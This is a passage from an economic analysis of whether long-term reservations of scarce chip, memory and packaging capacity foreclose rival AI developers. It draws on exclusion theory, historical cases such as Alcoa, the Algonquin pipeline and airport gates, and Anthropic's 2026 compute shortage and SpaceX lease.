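| 100 to 150 | 25% | Rival buys it for 100 | Incumbent keeps it |
| Above 150 | 25% | Rival buys it for 100 | Rival buys it for 150 |

Without the contract, the supplier and the incumbent together always end up with 100, either as the incumbent's value for the block or as the rival's payment. If the contract sets the rival's price at R, their expected gain is

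(R − 100) × (200 − R) ÷ 200

The joint gain to the supplier and the incumbent is largest at R = 150, where it is 12.5. The supplier gets 80 for certain instead of an average of 75, and the incumbent expects 32.5 instead of 25.

The rival's expected profit drops from 25 to 6.25. Two-thirds of that loss goes to the contracting pair. The rest disappears because in a quarter of cases the block stays with the designer that values it less. The pair would rather collect from the rival than shut it out, but they don't know in advance how much it would pay, so they sometimes set the price too high.

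The result depends heavily on the size of the penalty. If the supplier owes only the incumbent's lost profit of 20 (a value of 100 minus the price of 80), it will sell to any rival that offers more than 100, so the block always goes to whoever values it most.

The outcome also depends on whether the supplier and the incumbent can renegotiate. If a rival that values the block at 130 turns up, they could waive the penalty, sell for 115 and share the extra money. Spier and Whinston (1995) found in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract* that Aghion and Bolton's result fails when the contract can be renegotiated, but holds again once investment is also taken into account. In the reversed version, an incumbent that feels sure of its supply may spend more than it should on designing products around it. The block is then worth more to the incumbent, so a rival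 has to pay more to get it.

The chip contracts whose terms are public mostly penalize the customer rather than the supplier. Micron's customers forfeit their deposits if they walk away, which protects Micron but doesn't stop it from selling spare output to a newcomer. Suppliers presumably owe something when they fail to deliver, but companies don't publish those clauses. An investigator looking for exclusion should start with them.

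### Signing suppliers who expect the others to sign

In an example from Rasmusen and colleagues, a monopolist has 100 customers and a rival seller needs 15 of them to cover its costs. If the monopolist signs 86 customers to exclusive contracts, only 14 remain and the rival stays out. A customer that expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, since it expects no rival to enter, and it may sign without compensation.

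Now suppose the 100 are small component makers and the rival is a new chip designer that needs parts from 15 of them to make enough chips to pay for its design. No single component maker can bring the designer into the market by refusing to sign. They would all be better off if they all refused, but each will sign if it expects the others to sign and refuse if it expects the others to refuse. According to the same paper, Rasmusen had already applied the idea to suppliers in 1989.

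The incumbent can improve its chances by approaching suppliers one at a time. Suppose it needs signatures from 90 of 100 suppliers, and exclusion would earn it 10 per supplier and make each supplier lose 14. Paying 90 suppliers 14 each would cost 1,260, more than the total gain of 1,000. But once it has paid 70 of them, the last 20 signatures would cost at most 280 and bring in 300 from the 30 suppliers who haven't signed, so the incumbent would be willing to pay for them. The next ten suppliers can see that refusing wouldn't prevent exclusion, so they sign for free. Once suppliers understand this, the incumbent may not even have to pay the first 70.

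This works only if the incumbent can make take-it-or-leave-it offers. Otherwise, a supplier whose signature decides the outcome could demand most of the profit.

Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston refined the analysis in 2000. Rasmusen and colleagues replied that year, stressing that exclusion through customers or suppliers is profitable only under limited conditions. One method is to divide and conquer, paying a few parties well so that the others see no point in holding out. In *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers*, Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2016) showed that this fails if the parties can't see each other's offers, at least under the usual assumptions about what they believe the others were offered. This may matter for chip supply contracts, which are mostly confidential.

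*Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) tested the theory in a laboratory, with participants playing the seller and the buyers. Letting the buyers talk to each other made exclusion less likely when the seller had to make everyone the same offer. When the buyers could talk, letting the seller make them different offers made exclusion more likely.

The model fits memory badly because only three companies make HBM. If one maker's output is enough to launch a new accelerator, the incumbent has to sign up all three, and each knows that its own refusal would let the newcomer in. Each would therefore demand full compensation, and the Chicago objection would apply again. The model works better if the newcomer needs two of the three, perhaps because none has much spare output. Even then, the memory makers discuss their order books publicly every quarter, so they are unlikely to misjudge what the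 others are doing.

### What if the suppliers compete with each other?

The original models leave out competition among the customers who sign, but those customers are often rival companies. Fumagalli and Motta (2006), in *Exclusive Dealing and Entry, when Buyers Compete*, argued that fierce competition among them prevents exclusion. A customer that refuses to sign can buy cheaply from the new seller, undercut the customers that signed and take sales from them. Its orders alone may be enough to bring the new seller into the market. Because every customer can foresee this, none signs an exclusive contract.

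For chips, the equivalent is a memory maker that doesn't sign with Nvidia when its competitors do. It would have a new chip designer's orders to itself and could use the profits to expand. Something like this may be happening with AMD, which says it has long-term contracts with some memory suppliers. 박 (2026), in *AMD "메모리 공급사와 장기계약"…삼성전자로 추정*, reports that Samsung is thought to be the largest of them and supplies AMD with a good deal of HBM4. But a memory maker without spare cleanroom space can't expand for years, so this kind of competition is slow to protect newcomers.

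Wright (2009), in *Exclusive Dealing and Entry, When Buyers Compete*, corrected errors in Fumagalli and Motta's analysis and found that exclusion still occurs when economies of scale are large or the entrant's cost advantage is not too big. The incumbent and its customers keep the entrant out to protect industry profits. By analogy, a chip designer only slightly better than Nvidia would be easier to exclude than one that was much better.

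Simpson and Wickelgren (2007), in *Naked Exclusion, Efficient Breach, and Downstream Competition*, show that exclusive contracts can deter entry when customers compete with each other, even without economies of scale and even if customers can break the contract and pay damages. Competing customers would pass most of the savings from a cheaper supplier on to their own buyers, so they give up little by signing.

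This result is hard to apply to a shortage. Memory makers competing freely would pass some of a new designer's higher price on to others, for example by bidding up the price of machines and engineers as they expanded. While they can't expand, they keep the extra money as profit, as their margins show, so they have a lot to lose by turning a customer away.

### Contracts that get factories built

A long-term commitment may also be the reason a factory exists. Suppose a packaging line costs 100 to build and 20 to run, and only one chip designer can use its output, which it values at 180. Building the line creates 60 of value. But once the supplier has spent the 100, the designer can bargain over the 160 that remains after running costs. If they split it equally, the supplier gets 80, which is 20 less than it spent to build the line. A supplier that expects this won't build.

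Economists call this problem hold-up. A contract signed in advance at a price of 140 solves it, leaving the supplier with a profit of 20 and the designer with 40. The packaging lines that SPIL is dedicating to Nvidia resemble this case.

Ordinary memory is different, because a maker can sell it to thousands of other customers if one demands too low a price. The maker mainly fears a glut. Suppose a new production line costs 100, and its output will sell for 160 above running costs if the boom lasts and 20 if it doesn't. The line breaks even if the chance of a lasting boom is 57%. If a customer commits to pay 60 above running costs for half the output whatever happens, the break-even chance falls to 43%. A maker that thinks the odds are even will therefore build the line only with the contract.

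In this example, half the output would be worth 80 to the customer in a boom and 10 in a glut, so the commitment is worth its price only if the customer puts the chance of a boom above 71%. A customer that is more confident of a boom than its supplier can therefore get a factory built by taking on some of the risk. Other customers also benefit, because the maker still has the other half of the output to sell.

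Yet a contract that secures supply for one firm can make it less secure for others. In *Incomplete Contracts, Vertical Integration, and Supply Assurance*, Bolton and Whinston (1993) studied firms competing for scarce inputs and found that when one of them merges with the supplier, it worries less about supply, but the other firms may worry more. A capacity reservation is a partial version of such a merger.

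Suppose a supplier has 100 units of capacity and two designers want 60 each. Without a reservation, they get 50 each. If the first designer reserves 60, the second is left with 40. But if the reservation persuades the supplier to add 10 units, the second designer gets 50 again, and if the supplier adds 20, the second designer gets all 60. Whether the reservation hurts the second designer depends on how much capacity the supplier would have built anyway, which the supplier knows better than anyone else.

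### What the memory makers say about their contracts

SK Hynix's stated reason for long-term contracts is the one the efficiency case predicts. In July 2026 it told investors that firm purchase commitments would help it forecast demand and time its spending on plants and machines (박 and 권, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "10여개 고객과 5년 LTA"*, iNews24). It also said there is little risk of oversupply because its expansion rests on confirmed demand. By October it had signed agreements with 14 major customers, usually for five years and backed by deposits or similar guarantees.

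Samsung had signed ten large customers by then and was negotiating with ten more. It wants long-term agreements to cover 60–70% of its capacity in 2030, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*. Some of these customers make phones, cars or networking equipment. This range of customers suggests that the agreements are not meant to exclude rivals, since an incumbent trying to cut off its rivals' supply would not want suppliers to promise much of their output to many other companies.

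Companies have an interest in saying that their long-term contracts create supply, and the reasons they give investors are partly about profits. Sanjay Mehrotra, Micron's chief executive, said the agreements would "significantly enhance the durability and predictability" of the company's financial results. A supplier could want more durable and predictable results even if it added no capacity.

Spending figures are a better test, but they are inconclusive. Micron spent $19.6 billion on property, plant and equipment in the nine months to May 2026, almost twice as much as a year earlier. But it was still working with customers on the new agreements in March, according to its *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026), and high memory prices would probably have increased its spending even without them.

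SK Hynix also plans to spend much more in 2027 than in 2026, but it hasn't committed to filling its new fabs with machines. It will put up the buildings early, open their cleanrooms in stages and install machines as demand requires, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판"*. The agreements cover a little over half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, so it still bears the risk of a glut on the rest. The contracts seem to have made the company more willing to invest, though it remains cautious.

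A supplier that builds only for confirmed demand may build too little for customers who can't confirm theirs. A young chip designer can rarely promise to buy memory for five years or put down a large deposit, so a memory maker may leave its needs out when planning a fab, even without intending to exclude it. SK Hynix plans to keep the capacity outside its agreements free to respond to the market (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판*), but in a shortage that capacity will tend to go to the customers who can pay the most.

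Whether a long-term contract excludes rivals or creates supply depends more on when deliveries fall than on anyone's stated motives. SK Hynix expects memory to stay short until 2030 because new processes are harder to run and new fabs take a long time to build, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). A contract signed in 2026 can't do much to increase output in 2027, so for that year it mostly determines who gets the memory. For 2029 and 2030, it can help pay for fabs that the supplier might otherwise not equip. Micron's agreements run from 2026 through 2030, so they do both.

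Rivals are therefore hurt most in the first two or three years. A chip designer that survives those years may find more memory on the market than if nobody had signed long-term contracts, but a fab that opens in 2029 doesn't help a designer that runs out of money in 2027.

### Conditions for foreclosure

A long-term contract is likely to foreclose rivals only if all five of these conditions hold:

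1. Supply is fixed for the life of the contract. If a supplier can expand sooner, rivals can buy the new output or pay for it themselves. Memory and N3 wafers come close to meeting this condition into 2028, but packaging doesn't, because TSMC and others can add lines in about a year.

2. One buyer, or a few acting together, has reserved so much that the remainder can't keep rivals in business. The total under contract is a poor guide, because SK Hynix's 14 customers include companies that compete with each other. AMD expects its revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027 and says it can still secure more supply.

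3. Rivals can't get the capacity from whoever holds it. Resale, subleasing and renegotiation all weaken a lock-up. A cloud company can easily rent out spare accelerators, but a chip designer's claim on future wafers or memory is harder to pass on and usually needs the supplier's consent.

4. There is no good substitute. Some customers are moving from HBM stacks of 12 layers to stacks of 8 so that they can build more accelerators from the same supply. That stretches the memory a rival has, but it doesn't replace it.

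5. The gain from excluding rivals is larger than the cost. The buyer has to pay for the capacity and compensate suppliers for the customers they lose, while any other strong firms in its market share the benefit for free.

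## What happened when firms locked up scarce inputs in other industries?

Long-term contracts foreclose rivals only when several conditions hold at once, and theory can't show how often that happens. But firms have been booking scarce inputs ahead of their competitors for more than a century, and economists, regulators or judges have tried to work out how some of those bookings affected prices and entry. They mostly look at bookings that somebody complained about, so the sample probably overrepresents harmful ones.

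### Alcoa's electricity

Aluminium smelters use huge amounts of electricity, and around 1900 the cheapest usually came from falling water. By 1895, the company later called Alcoa was buying power from several hydroelectric firms. At least three of the contracts barred the supplier from selling power to anyone else for making aluminium. Judge Learned Hand set out this history in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), the appeal ruling that found Alcoa to be an unlawful monopoly.

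*Exclusion and Antitrust* treats these deals as pure exclusion, but Hand described the restrictions as part of ordinary supply contracts, and neither side disputed his facts. The deals therefore look more like modern supply agreements with exclusivity clauses than like payments to keep rivals out.

The 1987 article better explains why a supplier would agree to such a clause. A utility that turned aluminium makers away could still sell to steel companies, carmakers and towns, so it gave up little by signing. Memory makers could also sell elsewhere today, since ordinary memory now earns them about as much as HBM. But they would still lose any premium a desperate chip designer would pay.

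Alcoa's restrictions had little time to do any damage, because its patents kept everyone else out until 1909 anyway. In May 1912 the government sued, and three weeks later Alcoa consented to a court order that struck down several of its restrictive agreements. Alcoa hadn't told the government about some of the water-power clauses, and the trial judge believed its explanation that it had forgotten them. The clauses might therefore have stopped a newcomer for about three years, though the undisclosed ones may have had some effect after that. *Another Look at ALCOA* (Lopatka and Godek, 1992) rejects raising rivals' costs as the best explanation of the case. Whether the clauses did raise rivals' costs depends on how much other cheap power a newcomer could have bought, and a handful of contracts seems unlikely to have tied up most of it.

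Alcoa's later growth is a closer match for chip capacity. In 1912 it made just under 42 million pounds of aluminium ingot at two plants. In 1934 it made about 327 million pounds at five, a growth rate of nearly 10% a year, and no other company in the United States made any ingot during that time. Hand held that this expansion was also exclusion. He wrote that nothing had forced Alcoa to keep "doubling and redoubling its capacity before others entered the field." He ruled against Alcoa even though he was willing to assume it had behaved honestly after 1912.

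It is much less clear that customers suffered. Alcoa's profits had averaged about 10% of its capital, and Hand thought the threat of imports had probably capped its prices. He considered the size of the profit irrelevant, because Congress had forbidden monopolies whether or not they overcharged.

The charge against Alcoa that most resembles hoarding chip capacity failed. The government argued that the company had bought more water-power sites and deposits of bauxite (aluminium ore) than it needed, only to keep them from others. The Second Circuit judged the purchases by what Alcoa's managers had honestly expected to need. Its chairman, Arthur Davis, testified for seven weeks, the trial judge found him credible, and the appeal judges saw no reason to overturn that finding. Alcoa had left some of its power sites partly unused, but Judge Hand thought this proved very little about a company whose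 output had grown so fast. Nvidia could make the same defence, because when a firm's sales nearly double in a year, its managers can plausibly say they expected to need almost any quantity they ordered.

High costs may explain Alcoa's lack of rivals better than any contract does. Hanners (2017), in *Foreign and domestic entanglements*, points to the enormous set-up costs, energy needs and research spending, which few companies could afford. Events in the Second World War support this. Alcoa couldn't meet military demand, so the government paid to double the country's aluminium capacity between 1941 and 1943, and new producers entered, according to a presentation by the historian George David Smith.

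### Unused pipeline space in New England

The best-measured case of reserved capacity going to waste is the Algonquin pipeline, which carries natural gas into New England. Local gas utilities hold long-term contracts for much of its space, and their customers pay for them. Gas-fired power stations generate about half of the region's electricity, but most have no such contracts. They buy gas day by day, and on cold days they depend on space the utilities don't need.

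Marks, Mason and colleagues (2017), in *Vertical Market Power in Interconnected Natural Gas and Electricity Markets*, studied three years of hourly bookings at the pipeline's 117 delivery points. Utilities book space the day before and can change their bookings during the day. Most adjusted their bookings as the weather changed, and other buyers took the space they released. At ten delivery points, however, the utilities regularly held more space than they used and cancelled the excess in the last three hours of the day, too late for anyone else to ship gas. Two of the 27 companies that ran delivery points operated all ten.

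The amount averaged about 50,000 million British thermal units (MMBtu) a day. On 37 days it passed 100,000, or about 7% of the pipeline's capacity but 28% of what the power stations usually received. Those two companies also owned large amounts of generating capacity in the region, little of it fuelled by gas. When gas gets more expensive, gas-fired stations bid more to supply electricity. Every generator receives the price of the highest accepted bid, so the owner of a plant that doesn't run on gas earns more at no extra cost.

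The utilities also gave up little by letting the space go unused, because state rules made them pass on to their customers most of the income from selling spare capacity. A Connecticut utility kept 1 cent of each dollar, compared with 10 cents in Massachusetts and about 17 in Rhode Island. Eight of the ten delivery points were in Connecticut.

To estimate the effect on prices, Marks and colleagues first measured how power stations respond to the price of gas:

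gas bought = k × price^(−0.27)

where k is a number that changes from day to day with the weather and other conditions. The small exponent means that power stations barely cut back when gas gets dearer. If 10% of their gas disappears, the price has to rise by about 48% before they use 10% less. Marks and colleagues then added the unused space back in and calculated what gas would have cost. They found that the actual price was $1.68 per MMBtu higher on average, or 38%, and 68% higher in winter. Feeding the lower gas prices into a simulation of the electricity auction, they estimated that electricity had cost 20% more than it should have. Customers paid $3.6 billion extra over the three years, about half of it in the very cold winter of 2013–14.

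The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the pipeline, announced in February 2018 that its staff had examined public and confidential data and found no evidence of withholding (FERC, 2018). It called the study flawed but didn't explain how. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, had published an early version of the research and employed one of the four researchers. Eversource, one of the accused utilities, hired a consultancy that objected more specifically. It argued that regulated utilities need spare capacity because they have to serve their customers reliably under a range of conditions, according to 95 WXTK's *Eversource Cleared of EDF Accusation* (2018).

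Customers and energy buyers sued Eversource and Avangrid and lost. In *PNE Energy Supply LLC v. Eversource Energy* (2020), the First Circuit held that FERC had approved rules letting utilities keep space they weren't using, so the utilities couldn't be held liable for it in a private antitrust suit. The judges never decided whether the withholding had happened, but they remarked that FERC's "brief and conclusory" statement left them unsure how thorough its investigation had been.

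Caution, though a reasonable motive for holding spare space, doesn't explain these bookings well, because the contracts already guaranteed the two companies extra gas at any hour without notice. Other utilities on the same pipeline managed without large last-minute cancellations. But one of the two companies cancelled in the same way all summer, when the pipeline had plenty of room and withholding couldn't have raised prices. That looks more like habit than a deliberate scheme, and Marks and colleagues accept that they haven't proved intent.

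Unused space on a fully booked pipeline raises prices whatever the companies' reason for leaving it unused. The 38% estimate is less certain than the bookings data, because it assumes that other sellers would not have shipped less gas if the two companies had shipped more.

US rules were supposed to prevent this by letting the pipeline offer space to others when its holder doesn't schedule it. In 2000, the economists Paul Joskow and Jean Tirole recommended that electricity networks copy the idea. But a utility that schedules its space and cancels at dawn satisfies the rule without freeing anything. The pipeline's owner had no reason to object, since it earned about 99% of its revenue from reservations and 1% from the gas that flowed. A chip supplier with take-or-pay contracts would have as little reason to object.

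Among AI companies, Google most resembles the two utilities, because rival labs depend on capacity it has reserved. But Google would lose the whole rental price of a TPU it left idle, whereas the Connecticut utilities lost a hundredth of the rental price of the capacity they left idle.

### Airport gates and slots

An airline can't serve an airport without a gate. At many American airports the established airlines lease gates for decades, and some got those leases by guaranteeing the bonds that paid for the terminal. Some leases also let them veto further expansion. These leases can still keep competitors out twenty years after the terminal is built.

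AIR-21, a law passed in 2000, pushed larger airports to make room for new airlines if one or two airlines carried more than half of their passengers. To keep collecting certain fees and grants, these airports had to file plans showing how a newcomer could get gates and other facilities. Airports just above the 50% line are much like those just below it, so economists can attribute a difference in fares between the two groups to the law.

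*Barriers to Entry in the Airline Industry* (Snider and Williams, 2015) made that comparison and found that fares fell by 13.4% on routes with one covered airport and by 20.2% on routes with two. This is probably the cleanest evidence that control over a scarce facility raises prices, because it doesn't rely on a guess about what prices would have been otherwise. The study can't fully separate the effect of gates from that of everything else in the airports' plans, and its result strictly applies only to airports near the cutoff for coverage.

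According to the same airport plans, airlines that control gates charge higher fares only where gates are scarce compared with the number of flights. Where an airport has gates to spare, long leases don't seem to affect fares.

Some airports are short of runway time as well. At the most crowded ones, mainly outside the United States, an airline needs a slot, which is permission to land or take off at a given time. An airline that uses a slot at least 80% of the time keeps it for the same season next year. Oman Air reportedly paid $75 million for one pair of slots at London's Heathrow in 2016.

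A rule like this stops an airline from hoarding slots without flying, but an airline can meet it by running flights nobody needs. In December 2021, with the pandemic still keeping passengers away, Lufthansa's chief executive, Carsten Spohr, said the group would have to operate 18,000 unnecessary flights that winter to protect its slots. The European Union had already lowered the threshold to 50%. Ryanair, a low-cost rival, replied that Lufthansa should sell the seats cheaply and accused it of shielding its slots from competition.

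Airlines also waste slots in normal times, though less visibly. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that flights at America's few slot-controlled airports tended to have smaller planes and more empty seats than flights at similar airports without slots. Airlines might do this to hold slots cheaply, or because business travellers between New York and Washington like frequent departures, and flight data alone can't show which.

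Lufthansa's flights show how a use-it-or-lose-it rule for chips might go wrong. A cloud company that feared losing its allocation could install accelerators early and run low-value jobs on them. TSMC's checks on its customers' data centres would catch chips left in a warehouse, but would be unlikely to catch chips used this way.

### Beer, chemicals and the wider record

These cases attracted attention because something seemed to be wrong. Broader studies usually find less harm.

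Most beer in the United States reaches shops through local distributors. In the 1990s Anheuser-Busch, the largest brewer, pressed its distributors to carry only its own brands, and the Justice Department investigated. John Asker's *Diagnosing Foreclosure due to Exclusive Dealing* (2016) tested whether arrangements like these had hurt other brewers in the Chicago area. If exclusive distributors shut rivals out of the best routes to market, the rivals' beer should cost more to deliver where those distributors operate. Asker estimated costs from prices and a model of consumer demand, and found no sign that rivals' costs were higher in those areas.

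The beer study's result makes sense for an input that others can copy. A brewer dropped by its usual distributor can turn to another, and a distributor that wants to grow can buy more trucks. Nobody can respond to an HBM shortage that quickly, so the study is more informative about exclusive contracts in general than about booked chip capacity.

Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade reached a similar conclusion from a much wider set of cases. In a 2008 review of research on exclusive dealing and other restrictions between manufacturers and their dealers, they found that restrictions that manufacturers adopted voluntarily usually left consumers no worse off, and often better off. Restrictions that governments imposed, often because dealers had lobbied for them, tended to do harm. But most of the studies they reviewed concern the sale of finished goods such as beer, petrol and cars, and few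 involve an input whose supply took years to expand.

Marvin Lieberman's *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry* (1987) bears more directly on preemption. Economists had built many models in which an established firm keeps spare capacity so that newcomers expect a price war. Lieberman looked for this in 38 chemical products, whose plants, like chip fabs, are large, expensive and slow to build. He found that firms rarely held idle capacity to deter entry. They mostly had it because demand fluctuated and because new plants were so large that the market took time to need all their output.

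Lieberman's study is good evidence against the idea that firms commonly build plants just to leave them empty. It doesn't rule out Alcoa's strategy of building early and then filling the plants. It also covers only plants that firms owned, not output they had booked at another company's factory.

### Apple's memory and its first claim on TSMC

In November 2005, two months after launching the iPod nano, Apple announced agreements with Hynix, Intel, Micron, Samsung and Toshiba to supply it with flash memory through 2010. Apple would pay $1.25 billion in advance, which a small maker of music players could not have matched.

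Some of Apple's prepayment for flash memory created new supply. Intel and Micron, which received $500 million of it, announced a joint flash-memory venture the same day Apple announced its contracts. Flash prices dropped sharply in 2006 as manufacturers expanded, so any squeeze on competitors lasted only months. The prepayments couldn't cut off SanDisk, one of Apple's strongest rivals, because it made its own flash memory in a venture with Toshiba. Apple already dominated music players before it signed the contracts, so its later success isn't evidence that they hurt its rivals.

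Apple has done something similar with logic chips. It is usually the first big customer for each new TSMC process, and in 2023 it reportedly took about 90% of early N3 output. Its reservation delayed rivals by at most the time between its first N3 phone and the first competing phone on the same process generation.

| TSMC generation | Apple's first phone | First rival phone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
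| N7 | September 2018 | Huawei, October 2018 | 1 month |
| N5 | October 2020 | Huawei, October 2020 | None |
| N3 | September 2023 | Phones with MediaTek and Qualcomm chips, October 2024 | 13 months |

Even the 13 months for N3 probably overstates the effect, because MediaTek and Qualcomm used a cheaper, later version of the process and might have waited for it even if TSMC had offered them wafers in 2023. The N5 row makes Apple's rivals look better placed than they were, since US export rules cut Huawei off from TSMC just before its phone went on sale, and Qualcomm had chosen Samsung's factories for its next chip.

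Accelerator designers lost even less. Nvidia's first accelerators on the N7 and N5 families arrived about two years after Apple's phones. Accelerator dies are very large, so a few defects per wafer ruin many of them, and Nvidia would not have wanted the first wafers from an immature process. Apple's early orders may even have helped Nvidia by paying for production while TSMC learned to reduce defects. That changed with N3, which accelerator designers want at the same time as phone companies.

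### What separated the harmful cases

Only the gates and the pipeline come with a measured cost to customers, and FERC disputes the second.

| Case | Did the holder use the capacity? | Could rivals get more elsewhere? | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoa's power contracts | Yes | Probably | None |
| Alcoa's expansion | Mostly | Only by building at great cost | No US rival for decades; effect on prices unclear |
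| Gas pipeline | Not all of it | Not for years | Large, but disputed |
| Airport gates | Varied | Not at crowded airports | Large |
| Beer distributors | Yes | Yes | None found |
| Apple's flash memory | Yes | Within about a year | None measured |
| Apple and N3 | Yes | After about a year | Up to 13 months' delay |

The share of an input that a firm locks up is a poor predictor of how much others are harmed. Apple took about 90% of a new chip process's capacity and held its rivals back by a year at most. The two New England companies left about 7% of a pipeline empty on the worst days, and the price of gas rose sharply. This happened because the rest of the pipeline was full, nobody could enlarge it in time, and power stations couldn't do without the gas.

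Exclusivity clauses don't explain which cases did harm either. Alcoa's power contracts and the beer agreements had them, and neither seems to have done much damage. The pipeline contracts had none. The utilities were free to sell their spare space to anyone but chose not to, partly because income-sharing rules left them almost nothing to gain.

Locking up an input was most likely to cause harm when its supply couldn't grow and the holder lost little by leaving it unused. N3 wafers and memory meet the first condition into 2028. They don't fit the second well while accelerators sell for several times their cost, because a holder that leaves a wafer idle gives up a large profit. That would change in a slump, when a customer that has to pay under a take-or-pay contract anyway would lose little by leaving capacity idle.

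Chips can also sit idle after they leave the factory. If an accelerator waits six months for a data centre to get electricity, a lab that is short of compute is no better off during that time than if the chip didn't exist. Regulators looking for the equivalent of the empty pipeline should therefore check warehouses and half-finished data centres as well as order books.

Delay may also do more harm in AI than it did in phones. Phones with last year's chip still sell, so Qualcomm's customers could manage without N3 for a year, but an accelerator that is a year late has to compete with Nvidia's next generation.

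## Has reserved capacity decided which labs reach the frontier?

If capacity reservations had been shutting labs out of the frontier since 2023, labs that entered the compute market late would have been unable to buy enough at any price they could afford. New labs would have stopped reaching the frontier, and labs with more reserved compute would have had better models.

Other companies' reservations can harm a lab without excluding it from the frontier. A lab that gets its chips six months late, or pays twice as much for them, can still compete unless it runs out of money, customers or staff in the meantime. The most informative case is Anthropic, which chose to buy less compute than it might need and then ran short.

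### Why Anthropic held back

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why he wasn't buying far more compute if he expected AI to match a country full of geniuses within a year or two. Amodei answered that reserving and building data centres takes a year or two, so a lab has to order compute for 2027 based on a guess about its revenue that year.

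Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was an annualised $10 billion at the start of 2026.

| What happens to growth | Annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Annualised revenue, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold each year | $100 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Fivefold each year | $50 billion | $250 billion |
| Tenfold growth resumes a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion |

If Anthropic had relied on the first row and committed to $1 trillion of compute a year, it would owe four times its revenue in the second row and ten times its revenue in the third. Amodei said that such a commitment would bankrupt the company even with $800 billion in revenue, and that "there's no hedge on earth" that could prevent it.

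The reservation formula would allow an independent lab a larger order than it should place, because the formula treats a loss that bankrupts the company like any other loss. Google and Meta can cover losses from a bad forecast with advertising profits, so an independent lab with the same forecast should reserve less than they do, even if nobody is trying to exclude it.

Amodei also thinks that extra compute helps less than it appears to, because models improve with the logarithm of compute. In his example, a lab that raised research from 50% to 70% of its compute would train a model only 1.4 times as large. Patel objected that the gain would be substantial if a competitor were spending a trillion dollars. Amodei conceded that there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. Their disagreement depends on whether a lead in compute compounds, in which case a cautious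 lab could lose its place at the frontier.

Anthropic chose to spend enough to cover strong growth, but not another year of tenfold growth. Amodei said this was somewhat less than some competitors were spending.

### The shortage and the SpaceX lease

Anthropic then grew much faster than it had prepared for. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Amodei told developers in May that revenue and usage had grown at an 80-fold annual rate, when the company had planned for tenfold growth (Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026)).

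By the start of April, paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported that when Anthropic cut its limits at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own. Some customers switched, including ServeTheHome, a server review site, which moved the upkeep of one of its dashboards to OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, after repeated errors from Anthropic's service.

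Research probably suffered too, because a lab uses the same chips to serve customers and train models. Amodei had told Patel that when demand exceeds the forecast, "research gets squeezed". An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic was scheduling training around peak hours. Outsiders can't tell how much research Anthropic lost, though lost research is the most likely way for a shortage to push a lab off the frontier.

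To relieve its compute shortage, Anthropic agreed on 6 May to use all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis owned by a competitor, Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had acquired his AI lab, xAI. According to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the deal would provide more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month. The same day, the company doubled the five-hour limits on its coding tool for most paying customers and stopped lowering them at peak hours for individual subscribers.

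Colossus 1 was available because Musk had made the mistake Amodei feared. xAI had more chips than its Grok users needed, and it planned to keep running on the newer Colossus 2. Axios cited a report that SpaceX was using only 11% of its chips' potential, though it was unclear how much of the shortfall came from weak demand and how much from inefficiency. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report of a technical reason for the rental: slow connections and mismatched chips made it hard to link Colossus 1 to SpaceX's other data centres. SpaceX was also preparing to go public and preferred rental income to a write-down on idle hardware. The money outweighed Musk's hostility to Anthropic, which he had publicly attacked three months earlier.

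The SpaceX chips arrived about two months after the first widely reported limits. Without them, Anthropic would have waited much longer. Amazon had promised it nearly a gigawatt by the end of 2026, and Anthropic's big order with Google and Broadcom doesn't start to arrive until 2027.

Amazon and Google, which own shares in Anthropic and were its main suppliers, both signed large expansions with it that April, but those expansions mostly cover later years. The two companies may have had no spare chips in the spring, and they may also have kept chips for their own use. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". Neither Amazon nor Google has published how it divided its chips that season.

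### What the lease cost, and who else could have paid

Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months. Bloomberg reports the total in *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Either side could leave on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes, so Anthropic got chips quickly but could not count on keeping them. Musk wrote that the short term was "our request, not Anthropic's", as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) report in *Anthropic and SpaceX*.

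The price per chip is uncertain because the contract also covers part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, meaning its chips have the same total peak computing speed as that many Nvidia H100s. If the fee covered only Colossus 1, Anthropic would be paying about $5.70 per H100-equivalent hour, nearly three times the $1.95 that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates it was paying at the end of 2024. The true price must be lower, by an amount that depends on Anthropic's share of Colossus 2.

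Anthropic's accounts give firmer evidence of a premium for short-term compute. According to its amended prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. SpaceX probably supplied most of it, since it reported about $5.0 billion of revenue that quarter from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. At 48 cents it would have spent about $1.7 billion less, but some of that difference may have paid for extra research capacity rather than the premium.

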